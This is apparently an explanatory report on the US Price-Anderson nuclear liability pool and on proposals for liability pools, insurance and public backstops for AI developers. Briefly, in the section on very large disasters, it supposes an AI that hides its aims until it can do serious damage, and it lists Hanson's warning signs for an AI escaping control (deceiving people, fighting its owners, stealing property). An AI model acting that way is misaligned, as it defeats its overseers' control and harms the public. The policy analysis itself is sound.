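Each American nuclear operator buys a moderate amount of insurance and promises to help pay for an accident at any other operator's reactor. Together, these promises would provide about $15 billion after an accident. Until then, they cost the operators very little, and no operator deposits the worst-case loss. This system grew out of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and several proposals for AI would copy it.

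### How the pool replaced a government guarantee

In the 1950s, companies wanted to build nuclear reactors but could not buy enough insurance. *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Hanson, 2021) records the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chairman's approval of a draft report to Congress that describes how insurers and the government responded. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover, but by forming a pool they were able to offer nuclear operators $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act added a government commitment to pay the next $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at the sum of the two, $560 million.

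In 1975, Congress also required the owners of large reactors to help cover one another's liability. Each new reactor then added a contributor and reduced the government's share. When the commission licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private cover passed $560 million and the government's guarantee for large reactors effectively ended.

Congress has extended the act several times, most recently in March 2024, when President Biden signed an extension to December 31, 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that this is the deadline for bringing newly licensed reactors into the system, and that reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate. The draft Hanson approved had recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the system as reactor technology changed.

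### What each reactor owes after an accident

The U.S. Code's *Title 42* requires each large plant to carry the most liability insurance that private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms". That amount rose from $450 million to $500 million per site in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a lifetime limit for the site, so each claim paid leaves less for later accidents unless the insurers restore the limit.

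If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally by paying retrospective premiums. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* limits these to $158,026,000 per reactor for one accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025, of which 94 were operating and one was a closed California reactor that still takes part. If the claims exceed even this total, each owner can also owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The calculation is:

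*retrospective premiums = 95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion*

*with primary insurance = $15.01 billion + $0.5 billion = $15.51 billion*

*with the surcharge = $15.51 billion + 5% × $15.01 billion = $16.26 billion*

| Source of money | Who pays | Most it can provide | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The damaged site's insurers | $0.5 billion | Soon after the accident |
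| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | Over as long as seven calendar years |
| Surcharge | Owners of all 95 reactors | $0.75 billion | Only if claims and costs exceed the $15.5 billion above |
| Anything above the cap | Whoever Congress chooses | No fixed amount | If Congress acts |

An owner owes at most $24,714,000 per reactor in one calendar year for one accident, so paying the full $158.026 million per reactor takes seven annual payments, the last of about $9.7 million. All the owners together pay at most $2.35 billion a year. With the primary insurance, $2.85 billion is available in the first year, or 18% of the $15.5 billion. At 4% interest, all the retrospective premiums together are worth about $13.5 billion on the day of the first payment.

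If the annual limit on premiums leaves too little to pay valid claims, the government can advance the difference. The commission must ask Congress for the money, or borrow it from the Treasury if Congress has authorized that, so prompt payment of a large claim depends on a vote in Congress. Later premiums repay the advance with interest.

Paying afterward saves the operators a lot of money. Depositing the $15 billion in advance would cost them $750 million a year, or about $7.9 million per reactor, at the five-point cost of capital used in earlier examples. By comparison, their primary insurance cost an average of about $1.5 million per site in 2025.

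The weakness is that victims depend on owners' promises to pay after an accident. Each year, an owner must show that it can pay its retrospective premiums. It may use a surety bond, a letter of credit, a line of credit or an escrow account of government securities, or submit a certified statement showing enough cash flow or reserves. The last option is close to self-bonding, which worked badly for coal mines.

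If an owner does not pay, the commission pays instead and takes a lien, or legal claim, on all the owner's property. An owner that can afford to repay the commission but does not do so within 120 days faces a 30-day license suspension, then possible revocation. The government therefore bears the risk that an owner will default, whereas in a clearing house the surviving members bear most of it.

### Strict, channeled and capped liability

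After a severe release of radiation, the commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Operators must then give up most of their legal defenses. Victims have to prove their injury or damage, its cost and its connection to the radioactive material, but not that anyone was at fault. Congress added this rule in 1966 because many states did not have strict liability for nuclear accidents.

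Proving that an accident caused a cancer can still be hard, because the cancer may appear decades later and look like any other. Researchers have searched for genetic marks that would identify a tumor caused by radiation, but the draft Hanson approved describes that work as at a very early stage.

Channeling directs claims to the operator and its insurance, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore don't have to work out which of several companies to sue. Channeling also prevents insurers from selling cover for the same accident several times. If an operator, a builder and a supplier each bought $500 million of cover from the same insurers, one meltdown could cost those insurers $1.5 billion. For the same reason, ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents.

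The drawback is that suppliers have less reason to worry about their equipment harming outsiders. Suppliers and lenders value this protection highly. Japan agreed in March 2026 to help finance $40 billion of small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders hesitated because they feared liability for an accident. American officials assured them orally that they would not be liable, but by July nobody had put the assurance into legal terms, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which carried a Financial Times report.

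The cap on liability for a large reactor equals the amount the pool can provide, currently about $16.3 billion with the surcharge, so it changes with the number of reactors. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. Each closure eventually reduces what victims of an accident at another reactor could collect by up to $166 million at today's rates, without making the remaining reactors any safer.

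Congress has promised to consider providing compensation beyond the liability cap. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggested funding sources and at least one compensation plan. The statute commits Congress to do whatever it decides is necessary for "full and prompt compensation" and leaves it free to tax reactor owners. This is a weak public backstop because the statute only guarantees that Congress will follow this procedure, whatever sum results.

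The court must also protect people whose injuries appear later. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, if damages from an accident may exceed the cap, nobody may pay out more than 15% of the cap, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for undiscovered illnesses.

### How insurers price a risk with few accidents

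Between 1957 and 2018, American nuclear insurers received claims for 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses. Insurers can learn almost nothing about the probability of a catastrophe from this record, so they rely on judgment to set their prices.

Nuclear liability pools handle uncertainty by spreading the risk across companies and over time. According to the 2021 draft, American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells this cover, had 23 member companies with more than $300 billion of combined surplus capital. Pools expect to pay for a loss partly from premiums already collected and partly from future ones. At the average premium, the 54 plants counted in Environment America's *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* would together pay about $81 million a year, so one $500 million loss would use up about six years of the industry's premiums.

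An insurer can plan that far ahead only if its customers stay, and reactor owners have to stay. Nuclear premiums have also been much steadier than cyber insurance premiums. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear insurers raised their prices only modestly and increased cover from $140 million to $160 million. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they increased it from $200 million to $300 million.

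American Nuclear Insurers adjusts premiums after inspecting plants, as Trout reported, but a higher premium alone probably gives owners little incentive to improve. If a poor inspection raised the average site's premium by a fifth, the owner would pay an extra $300,000 a year, which is very little for a nuclear plant. The risk of losing cover is a much stronger incentive, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend the license of a plant without adequate financial protection.

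Other reactor owners also have a reason to care how safe a plant is, since each could owe $158 million per reactor for someone else's mistake. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice. This is weak evidence that shared liability makes companies watch one another, because retrospective premiums were then only about $5 million per reactor. The owners were probably more worried that another accident would turn the public and regulators against all of them.

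### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on March 28, 1979. Insurers had $140 million of coverage available and started paying almost immediately. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, insurance adjusters advanced them money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some families did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action for economic losses.

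The insurers paid about $71 million in total, roughly half of what was available. Claims took $42 million and expenses took $29 million. The 59% that went to claims is higher than the 42% that victims received in Shavell's survey of the tort system, though claimants may have had to pay their own lawyers out of their share. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that a fund with money ready can help people within days. But it was an easy test financially, because the accident had no detectable health effects. No American accident since has exceeded the primary insurance either, so nobody knows how well collecting retrospective premiums would work.

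Cleaning up the damaged plant took about 12 years and cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal expenses. The commission has since required owners to carry separate insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged plant.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors released radiation. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable without a cap, but required it to have only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) of financial security for the site.

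The draft Hanson approved puts the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars, over 130 times the required security. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, which is 60 times the required security. The $200 billion figure probably includes costs at the plant itself.

TEPCO could not pay such sums, so its unlimited liability did not protect victims. The Japanese government set up a fund in 2011 to finance compensation, and in 2012 it put ¥1 trillion of capital into TEPCO and took control of the company. This kept TEPCO solvent while it paid claims and worked on the damaged reactors. Other nuclear operators also had to contribute to the fund, so Japan created a pool after the accident, with the government providing the money first.

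How much the American system would provide for a similar disaster depends on what counts as one incident. The Congressional Research Service treats releases from three reactors at one site as three incidents, which would raise the cap to $47.8 billion, a little over half of the $90 billion estimate. If a court treated them as one incident, the cap would be $16.3 billion, or 18% of the estimate.

With three incidents, the maximum annual payment would also triple, to about $74 million per reactor. The 2021 draft examined the finances of a selection of owners and concluded that the highest annual payment they could afford was between $20 million and $50 million. Above that, small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The commission could let them pay some of the money later, with interest, but victims would then wait longer unless the government advanced it.

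Plant owners' own risk studies show a similar gap. The owners estimated that the most extreme accidents they modeled would cause off-site economic costs ranging from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The pool would cover the lowest figure in full but only 29% of the highest. Its size depends on the number of reactors and how much each owner can afford, neither of which indicates how much damage an accident might do.

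### The dispute over the cap

Environment America, an advocacy group, calls the cap a subsidy and says taxpayers would pay for any damage above it. Taxpayers might pay, but only if Congress voted for it; otherwise, the victims would bear the loss. In either case, operators would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents their reactors could cause.

The average value of the subsidy may be fairly small. Suppose the 95 reactors together have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion accident. Damage above the cap would then average about $184 million a year, or $1.9 million per reactor. If the chance were one in 10,000, the average would be about $190,000 per reactor. Nobody knows the true probability, and insurers would charge several times these amounts if they were willing to sell the cover at all.

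The effect on incentives could be larger. Suppose a company with one reactor and $10 billion of other assets causes $50 billion of damage. Without a cap, it could lose all $10 billion. With the cap, it owes the same retrospective premium as every other owner, at most $166 million including the surcharge. It would still lose its reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful, but the cap removes almost all of the extra penalty for harming outsiders.

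Supporters reply that without the cap there might be no industry and no fund. Senators Shelley Moore Capito and Tom Carper credited the act with providing the "necessary certainty" for nuclear power to expand (Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito, *Capito, Carper Secure Key Nuclear Energy Extension in Funding Bill*). Power companies and suppliers have repeatedly told Congress that they probably wouldn't take part without some limit on liability. Their testimony is weak evidence because they benefit from the limit, but suppliers' reluctance in the 1950s seems believable, since insurers offered only $60 million of coverage at the time.

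The pool can also give victims more than unlimited liability would. In the example, if there were no cap and no pool, victims could recover at most $10.5 billion by suing the company, including the primary insurance, while the capped pool would provide up to $16.3 billion.

However, a pool only has to cap what each member owes for its competitors' accidents, since few companies would accept an unlimited share of those. Congress could keep the pool and still let victims collect any remaining damages from the company that caused them. In the example, this would raise the available money to about $26 billion and put the company's other assets back at risk.

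Japan's experience suggests that operators could operate under such a rule. Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan had 54 reactors, all under unlimited liability. Investors may not have taken that liability very seriously, though, because they expected the government to rescue an operator after a major accident, as it did. Even so, the case for limiting each member's contribution is much stronger than the case for capping the liability of the company at fault.

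### What makes the pool workable

The American pool has many contributors, so each owes only about 1% of the total. With ten reactors instead of 95, owners would have to promise $1.5 billion per reactor to provide the same $15 billion.

New reactor designs may not add much to the pool. A group of small reactors at one site can count as a single reactor if each has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $166 million with the surcharge, instead of $996 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. They need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that up to the old limit of $560 million.

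Contributors also need a steady income, because they may have to pay for seven years. A utility can make these payments more easily if its regulator lets it recover the cost from customers. An owner that sells electricity in a competitive market may be unable to raise its prices. Companies with several reactors owe more, and one with ten would owe about $247 million a year after a single accident.

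Most importantly, an accident at one reactor must not bankrupt the owners of the others. Ordinarily it wouldn't, because a meltdown in Pennsylvania does not stop a reactor in Arizona from generating electricity. But a government might close other reactors after an accident, especially if they shared the same design flaw. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's other reactors gradually shut down, and by May 2012 none were operating. Their owners had to buy more fuel for other power stations, and several reported heavy losses.

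If a similar shutdown left the owners of 30 of the 95 American reactors unable to pay, the annual total would fall from $2.35 billion to about $1.6 billion, and the commission would have to cover the other $740 million. Over seven years, it might have to advance $4.7 billion. If all the owners stopped paying, the $15 billion pool would become a government loan secured largely by closed reactors. Threatening to suspend the owners' licenses would put little pressure on them, because their reactors would already be shut down.

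## Pools and public backstops for AI developers

Reactor owners pooled their liability because insurers would not sell them enough cover, and AI developers now have the same problem. Several proposals would have developers share one another's losses, with or without a government backstop. But there are only about five frontier developers, and one disaster could weaken all of them.

### What insurers leave out

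OpenAI reportedly has no more than $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. Specialist AI insurers sell policies to other businesses with limits of $25 million to $50 million.

Ordinary insurers, meanwhile, are preparing to stop covering AI losses. More than 60 groups of American property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude them from business policies, mostly using standard wording that became available in January 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed broader wording that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they file, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

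These policies already excluded most catastrophes. Trout finds it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer whose model shut down a power grid would probably collect nothing, even if its policy did not exclude AI.

Insurers worry most about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and one flaw would hit them all, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

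Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that concerns about AI being hard to insure were exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and expected a separate market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. That seems plausible for everyday losses. For catastrophes, Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would be willing to sell much more than $500 million of cover alone.

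### Four proposals for sharing the loss

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts nuclear liability rules to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable to outsiders, up to a legal cap, and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable. A statute could define the covered event by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the thing damaged.

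Trout's exclusive liability rule would simplify claims by sending them straight to the developer. At present, someone harmed by an AI agent might sue the business that used it, and that business could recover little from the developer. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. But under Trout's rule, a hospital that gave an agent dangerous permissions would escape liability for the result. Trout thinks users have less influence over safety as models become more autonomous, but they still choose what a model may control.

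The cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits liability, so victims gain if the law sets the cap well above what a developer could pay and requires insurance. He suggests that liability far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But Anthropic had roughly $240 billion after it went public, so a $200 billion cap could now protect a developer that was able to pay more. Trout also says that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. That is a reason to limit how much insurance a developer must buy, which a legislature could do without limiting the developer's liability.

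In 2025, Trout proposed requiring the few developers at the frontier to carry about $2 billion or more in insurance. The insurance would have to cover named catastrophes without the usual exclusions. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer that a business owns and uses to insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, but a loss paid by a captive still falls on its parent.

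Since insurers would probably refuse to sell this cover individually, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay premiums in advance, elect the board and get back any surplus. If developers didn't form one, the government would make insurers form a joint underwriting association, which would share the risk among them and charge higher premiums. Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist developed the idea of a mutual further in September 2026. Their version would also pool its members' safety research.

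Friedman would collect the money after an accident. His "shared residual liability" is modeled on state guaranty associations, which pay a failed insurer's claims with money from other insurers. If a developer caused $70 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $50 billion. Each share would depend on a risk score based on factors such as the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

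CSIS proposes a layered public backstop. It cites a July 2026 report by 37 authors from insurers, AI developers and research groups, which suggested about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The federal government would pay only for losses above both layers. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare this system now but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its terms.

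| Proposal | Source of the money | What triggers payment | Does the money exist before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums and insurers' capital | A claim against the developer for a named catastrophe | Partly |
| Mutual | Members' premiums, and any starting capital or reinsurance | A covered claim against a member | Only what members have already paid in |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers | Damage beyond what the responsible developer can pay, or another set threshold | No |
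| Layered federal backstop | Private cover, then the industry, then taxpayers | A certified AI catastrophe above a set loss | Mostly not |

Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC writes safety standards and sells insurance, and that its investors include Benjamin Mann of Anthropic. AIUC could gain if governments required either one. A note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that Trout completed the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it. Fathom, a nonprofit, funded the CSIS paper and developed the system of licensed private verifiers that the paper recommends. These interests are a good reason to be skeptical of claims that insurers or verifiers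 would supervise AI well, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### How one disaster could weaken every member

If one developer in a pool of five leaves a $50 billion shortfall, the other four owe $12.5 billion each. The same shortfall would be about $530 million per reactor if it were spread over the 95 reactors in the nuclear pool.

Large companies can raise $12.5 billion in normal times, but they may struggle to do so after a disaster. Suppose an AI agent disables hospitals in several countries, and governments suspend all similar agents until they understand the cause. The other developers lose revenue but still have to pay for the computers they have leased. Their share prices fall, and banks become reluctant to lend just as each developer has to pay $12.5 billion into the pool.

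A developer whose value fell from $500 billion to $10 billion could not raise that much by selling shares. This is wrong-way risk across a whole industry. Ownership makes it worse. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a company called on to pay for another's accident may also have lost money on its shares in that company.

Suppose each of the four has a 50% chance of being able to pay after such a disaster. On average, the pool collects $25 billion of the $50 billion. If each one's ability to pay is independent of the others', there is about a 6% chance that victims get nothing. If one government decision determines whether all of them can pay, the average is still $25 billion, but the chance that victims get nothing is 50%, about eight times as high.

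Some members would be much more able to pay than others. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising and could probably pay $12.5 billion even if governments suspended their AI models, but OpenAI or Anthropic might not be able to. The pool would then depend mainly on the diversified companies, which have the least reason to join voluntarily.

CSIS raises another objection to copying the nuclear pool. A reactor accident happens at a known place under one regulator, while a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no regulator in common. Adding up those losses might take months, and the other developers' finances could worsen in the meantime. Several developers could also become liable at once if they had all used the same faulty software, which would leave the pool with fewer members to cover a larger loss.

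### Money paid in and money promised

The amount a pool can provide after an accident is

*money available = money already paid in + promised contributions that members can still pay*

The table compares three pools, each designed to provide $50 billion. It assumes that the developer that causes the accident goes bankrupt and that holding money in advance costs the usual five percentage points a year. The mixed pool collects $4 billion from each of the five members in advance, and each of the four remaining members owes another $7.5 billion after the accident.

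| Pool | Yearly cost per member | Available if all four survivors pay | Available if two pay | Available if none pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paid in advance | $500 million | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Mixed | $200 million | $50 billion | $35 billion | $20 billion |
| All promised | Close to zero | $50 billion | $25 billion | Nothing |

Promises to pay after a disaster are cheap largely because they may be worthless by then. But one large accident could use up money paid in advance, and the surviving members would then have to refill the fund when they could least afford to.

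Premiums alone would build the fund slowly. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit, they would together pay $600 million to $1 billion a year. A mutual would then need 50 to 83 years without a claim to collect $50 billion. A single $2 billion claim would use up two to three years' premiums. A new mutual would therefore need starting capital from its members, reinsurance, or catastrophe bonds like those AI Frontiers described.

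Trout thinks paying in advance also changes members' behavior. American reactor owners became liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but they created a mutual and an effective system of self-regulation only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance. The timing fits his argument, but the accident itself is an obvious alternative explanation, and the contributions owners had promised were small at the time.

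A sensible compromise would be to collect money in advance from developers whose business depends on frontier AI, and accept promises to pay later from companies with large businesses elsewhere. This would favor the specialists' biggest competitors, but the specialists' promises are less reliable. Instead of paying in advance, a specialist could provide a bank guarantee. At a fee of 2% a year, guaranteeing a $7.5 billion promise would cost $150 million a year. The guarantee would be reliable only if the bank could withstand a crash in AI shares.

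### Watching competitors without colluding

The small number of developers makes a pool fragile, but it also gives each member more reason to watch the others. Suppose one developer in a pool of five has a 1% annual chance of leaving a $50 billion shortfall for the others to cover. If it halves that chance, each of the other four saves an average of $62.5 million a year. In a pool with 94 other members, each would save less than $3 million.

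Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing tools that detect dangerous behavior in AI models and by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits. A developer now has little reason to pay for such tools because competitors can easily copy them. If every accident, including a competitor's, could cost it billions, it would benefit even when a competitor used its tools.

Peer monitoring has worked in the nuclear industry. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums. Once, after its warnings about a plant were ignored, the institute shared them with the owner's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants, so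 this is only indirect evidence about how a pool that pays outsiders would work.

AI developers would also find it harder than nuclear power companies to inspect one another. Power companies in different states rarely compete directly, but an inspector who studied how a competing AI developer trained its models would learn its most valuable secrets. Trout suggests that members lend engineers to the mutual, as they do in the nuclear industry. Permanent staff, with a long ban on joining a competitor afterward, would protect those secrets better.

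Trout also argues that developers need to check one another even if all of them mean well. Suppose five developers independently consider releasing a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

*1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%*

A mutual could reduce that risk by refusing to insure the release. But if the law required insurance and the mutual was the only seller, the power to refuse would give established developers a veto over newcomers. They could set standards that suited their own methods, or take a year to approve a competitor's model.

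The members might also agree to take too little care. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping standards low. Strict liability largely removes that incentive, because a developer has to pay even if it was as careful as its competitors.

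American antitrust law already allows some cooperation. Under the "rule of reason", courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, and Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass. He suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. The exemption should probably cover only incident reports, testing methods and minimum safeguards, not prices or customers. An agreement to delay a release could serve either safety or profits, so it would need a regulator's approval. The government could also let developers buy cover from a joint underwriting association if the mutual rejected them.

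Careful developers might still pay for careless ones. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure a developer's size. If a third developer caused an accident, two developers of the same size would owe the same contribution, even if only one of them spent $1 billion a year on safeguards. To charge safer developers less, Friedman's score would need to include tests and inspections, with all the difficulties of judging an individual developer's safety.

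The pool would normally pay only after the developer at fault could pay no more. That preserves most of the developer's incentive to be careful, but Friedman worries about bankrupting a company that might be close to a breakthrough in safety. He therefore also considers having the pool pay for damage above a fixed threshold. If the threshold were $10 billion, a developer with $100 billion that caused $50 billion of damage could pass $40 billion of the cost to its competitors. Friedman suggests treating such payments as loans to the developer. Loans seem much better than letting an official excuse a favored company from its debts.

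Friedman even sees an advantage in the remaining moral hazard, because developers who expected their competitors to become reckless would press them harder to be careful. That pressure helps only if developers have some way to enforce it, such as inspections or the power to refuse cover. Without one, Google could owe billions because a startup took a risk that Google had no power to stop.

### Disasters too large for any fund

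Some losses, such as human extinction or another $16 trillion pandemic, are far beyond what five developers could pay. Three proposals would charge developers for creating such risks, though the charges are not meant to cover the harm.

Trout would make developers buy cover from the government, at a fee that reflected the risk. If a developer had a one-in-10,000 annual chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic, the fee would be

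*$16 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1.6 billion a year*

If the developer halved the risk, it would save $800 million a year. Trout compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which makes a company pay for the harm its activity is expected to cause others. The fee would therefore deter risk-taking before any accident happened.

The probability is hard to estimate, and the fee depends heavily on it. The fee is $16 million if the probability is one in a million and $16 billion if it is one in 1,000. Weil and Arnold rejected a tax on AI risk because of this difficulty. Trout proposes surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. This gives experts a reason to be honest, but it can't produce a good estimate if none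 of them knows enough to make one.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic funding, which favors projects with many supporters. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $16 million if four developers each gave $1 million, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. With so few developers, the system would be easy to exploit. One developer could give $1 million to its favorite project and secretly repay three others for doing the same, which would bring the project $12 million of public money.

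Gabriel Weil prefers to charge developers through the courts. When a lesser accident shows that a developer risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation it awarded. Suppose *q* is the annual chance of the disaster, *L* is its cost and *p* is the annual chance of a lesser accident that reveals the danger. For the developer to expect to pay as much as the harm it risks, the punitive damages would have to be

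*D = qL / p*

For the same $16 trillion pandemic risk, *qL* is $1.6 billion. The punitive damages are $3.2 billion if the chance of a revealing accident is 50% a year, but $80 billion if it is 2%. Many developers could not pay $80 billion, so punitive damages would need financial assurance too, at least where revealing accidents are rare.

This approach makes better use of what developers know. A developer with good evidence that its model is safe would expect to pay little, even if outside experts were alarmed. A court could also examine the details of a real accident, though it would still have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been.

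The main weakness is that a disaster may come without a lesser accident first. Someone could use a model to make a virus that caused a pandemic on the first attempt, and a model that concealed its aims might behave well until it could do serious damage. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the lesser accident did $100 million of harm, punitive damages of $3.2 billion would be 32 times that amount. The limit comes from the Constitution, so an ordinary statute might not remove it.

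The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a formula that would spare courts from estimating the probability of disaster. It is meant for the danger that an AI system rapidly improves itself and escapes control:

*D = (M + H) × F^N*

Here *D* is the damages owed, *H* is the actual harm, and *M* and *F* are numbers set by law, with *F* greater than 1. *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI system: whether it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people, changing its values, fighting its owners for control, or stealing property. The eighth is whether its owners monitored it negligently.

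If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 2, an accident that does $100 million of harm and has five of the signs costs the developer about $3.5 billion. Because of *M*, even an incident that did very little damage would be expensive if it had many of the signs. The formula is easier to apply than a probability estimate, but each extra sign doubles the damages, so lawyers would dispute every one. The formula also largely misses human misuse, because a model that helped a terrorist design a virus might have only one or two of the signs.

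None of these proposals could compensate everyone after a disaster on this scale. Trout's fee would collect a ten-thousandth of the pandemic's cost each year. The government could borrow more, but much of the debt would fall on taxpayers whom the disaster had also harmed. Helping the worst-off victims would still be worthwhile, but it would only redistribute the loss.

### The cost of a free backstop

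Governments can pay victims of smaller catastrophes, but the terms affect how careful developers are. Suppose a developer with $100 billion could cause a $100 billion accident, and a precaution costing $500 million a year would cut the annual chance from 2% to 1%. If the developer has to pay for the whole accident, the precaution saves it an average of $1 billion a year. If the government pays everything above $20 billion without charging the developer, the precaution saves the developer an average of only $200 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

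The United States provides something similar for terrorism. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, it has promised to share insurers' largest terrorism losses, and insurers pay no premium for this in advance. The July report that CSIS cites warned that this works as a subsidy and found evidence that it had made companies less careful. A flat charge does not solve the problem, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The federal fund for oil spills, for example, relies on a fixed tax per barrel. Trout expects funds like this to create the worst moral hazard.

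CSIS argues that a backstop that is never triggered costs nothing. It would require no payouts, but developers could take less care from the day Congress promised to cover their losses. It is therefore reasonable to wait for better data before making the promise, though an accident might happen first. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government meanwhile require insurers to price hypothetical severe AI disasters, as it has for years with terrorist attacks. The estimates would be guesses, but they would show where insurers expected their cover to run out.

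The law also has to define the trigger precisely. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024. CSIS wants the statute to specify which failures of AI models count, how large the combined losses must be and which official decides whether the trigger has been met.

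Refusing to create a backstop would not necessarily make developers more careful. Trout points out that they may expect a rescue anyway if the government considers their industry vital to the economy or national security. A public backstop with a charge that rose with the risk would be better than a free rescue that everyone expected. The government could also pay victims promptly and take over their claims against the developer. In the example, the developer could then still lose its $100 billion, so the precaution would again be worth buying.

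## One AI developer sized under each regime

In this example, where every input is assumed, a regulator reviews an AI developer's collateral at the end of months 3, 6 and 9. The developer releases a more capable model at the start of month 7, and in month 8 that model suddenly causes $10 billion of harm. How much victims collect, and how soon, depends on the kind of assurance the law required.

| Input | Assumed value |
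|---|---|
| Collateral for the older model, left unchanged in month 6 | $0.5 billion |
| Collateral that the new model justifies | $8.1 billion |
| Time to test a model, set an amount and collect it | A month and a half |
| What victims recover from the developer beyond its assurance | Nothing |
| Net cost of holding collateral | 4% of its value a year |
| Pool | Each of five developers deposits $2 billion against its own accidents and owes up to $2 billion for another member's |
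| Payment of what pool members owe | Four equal yearly installments, starting a year after the accident |

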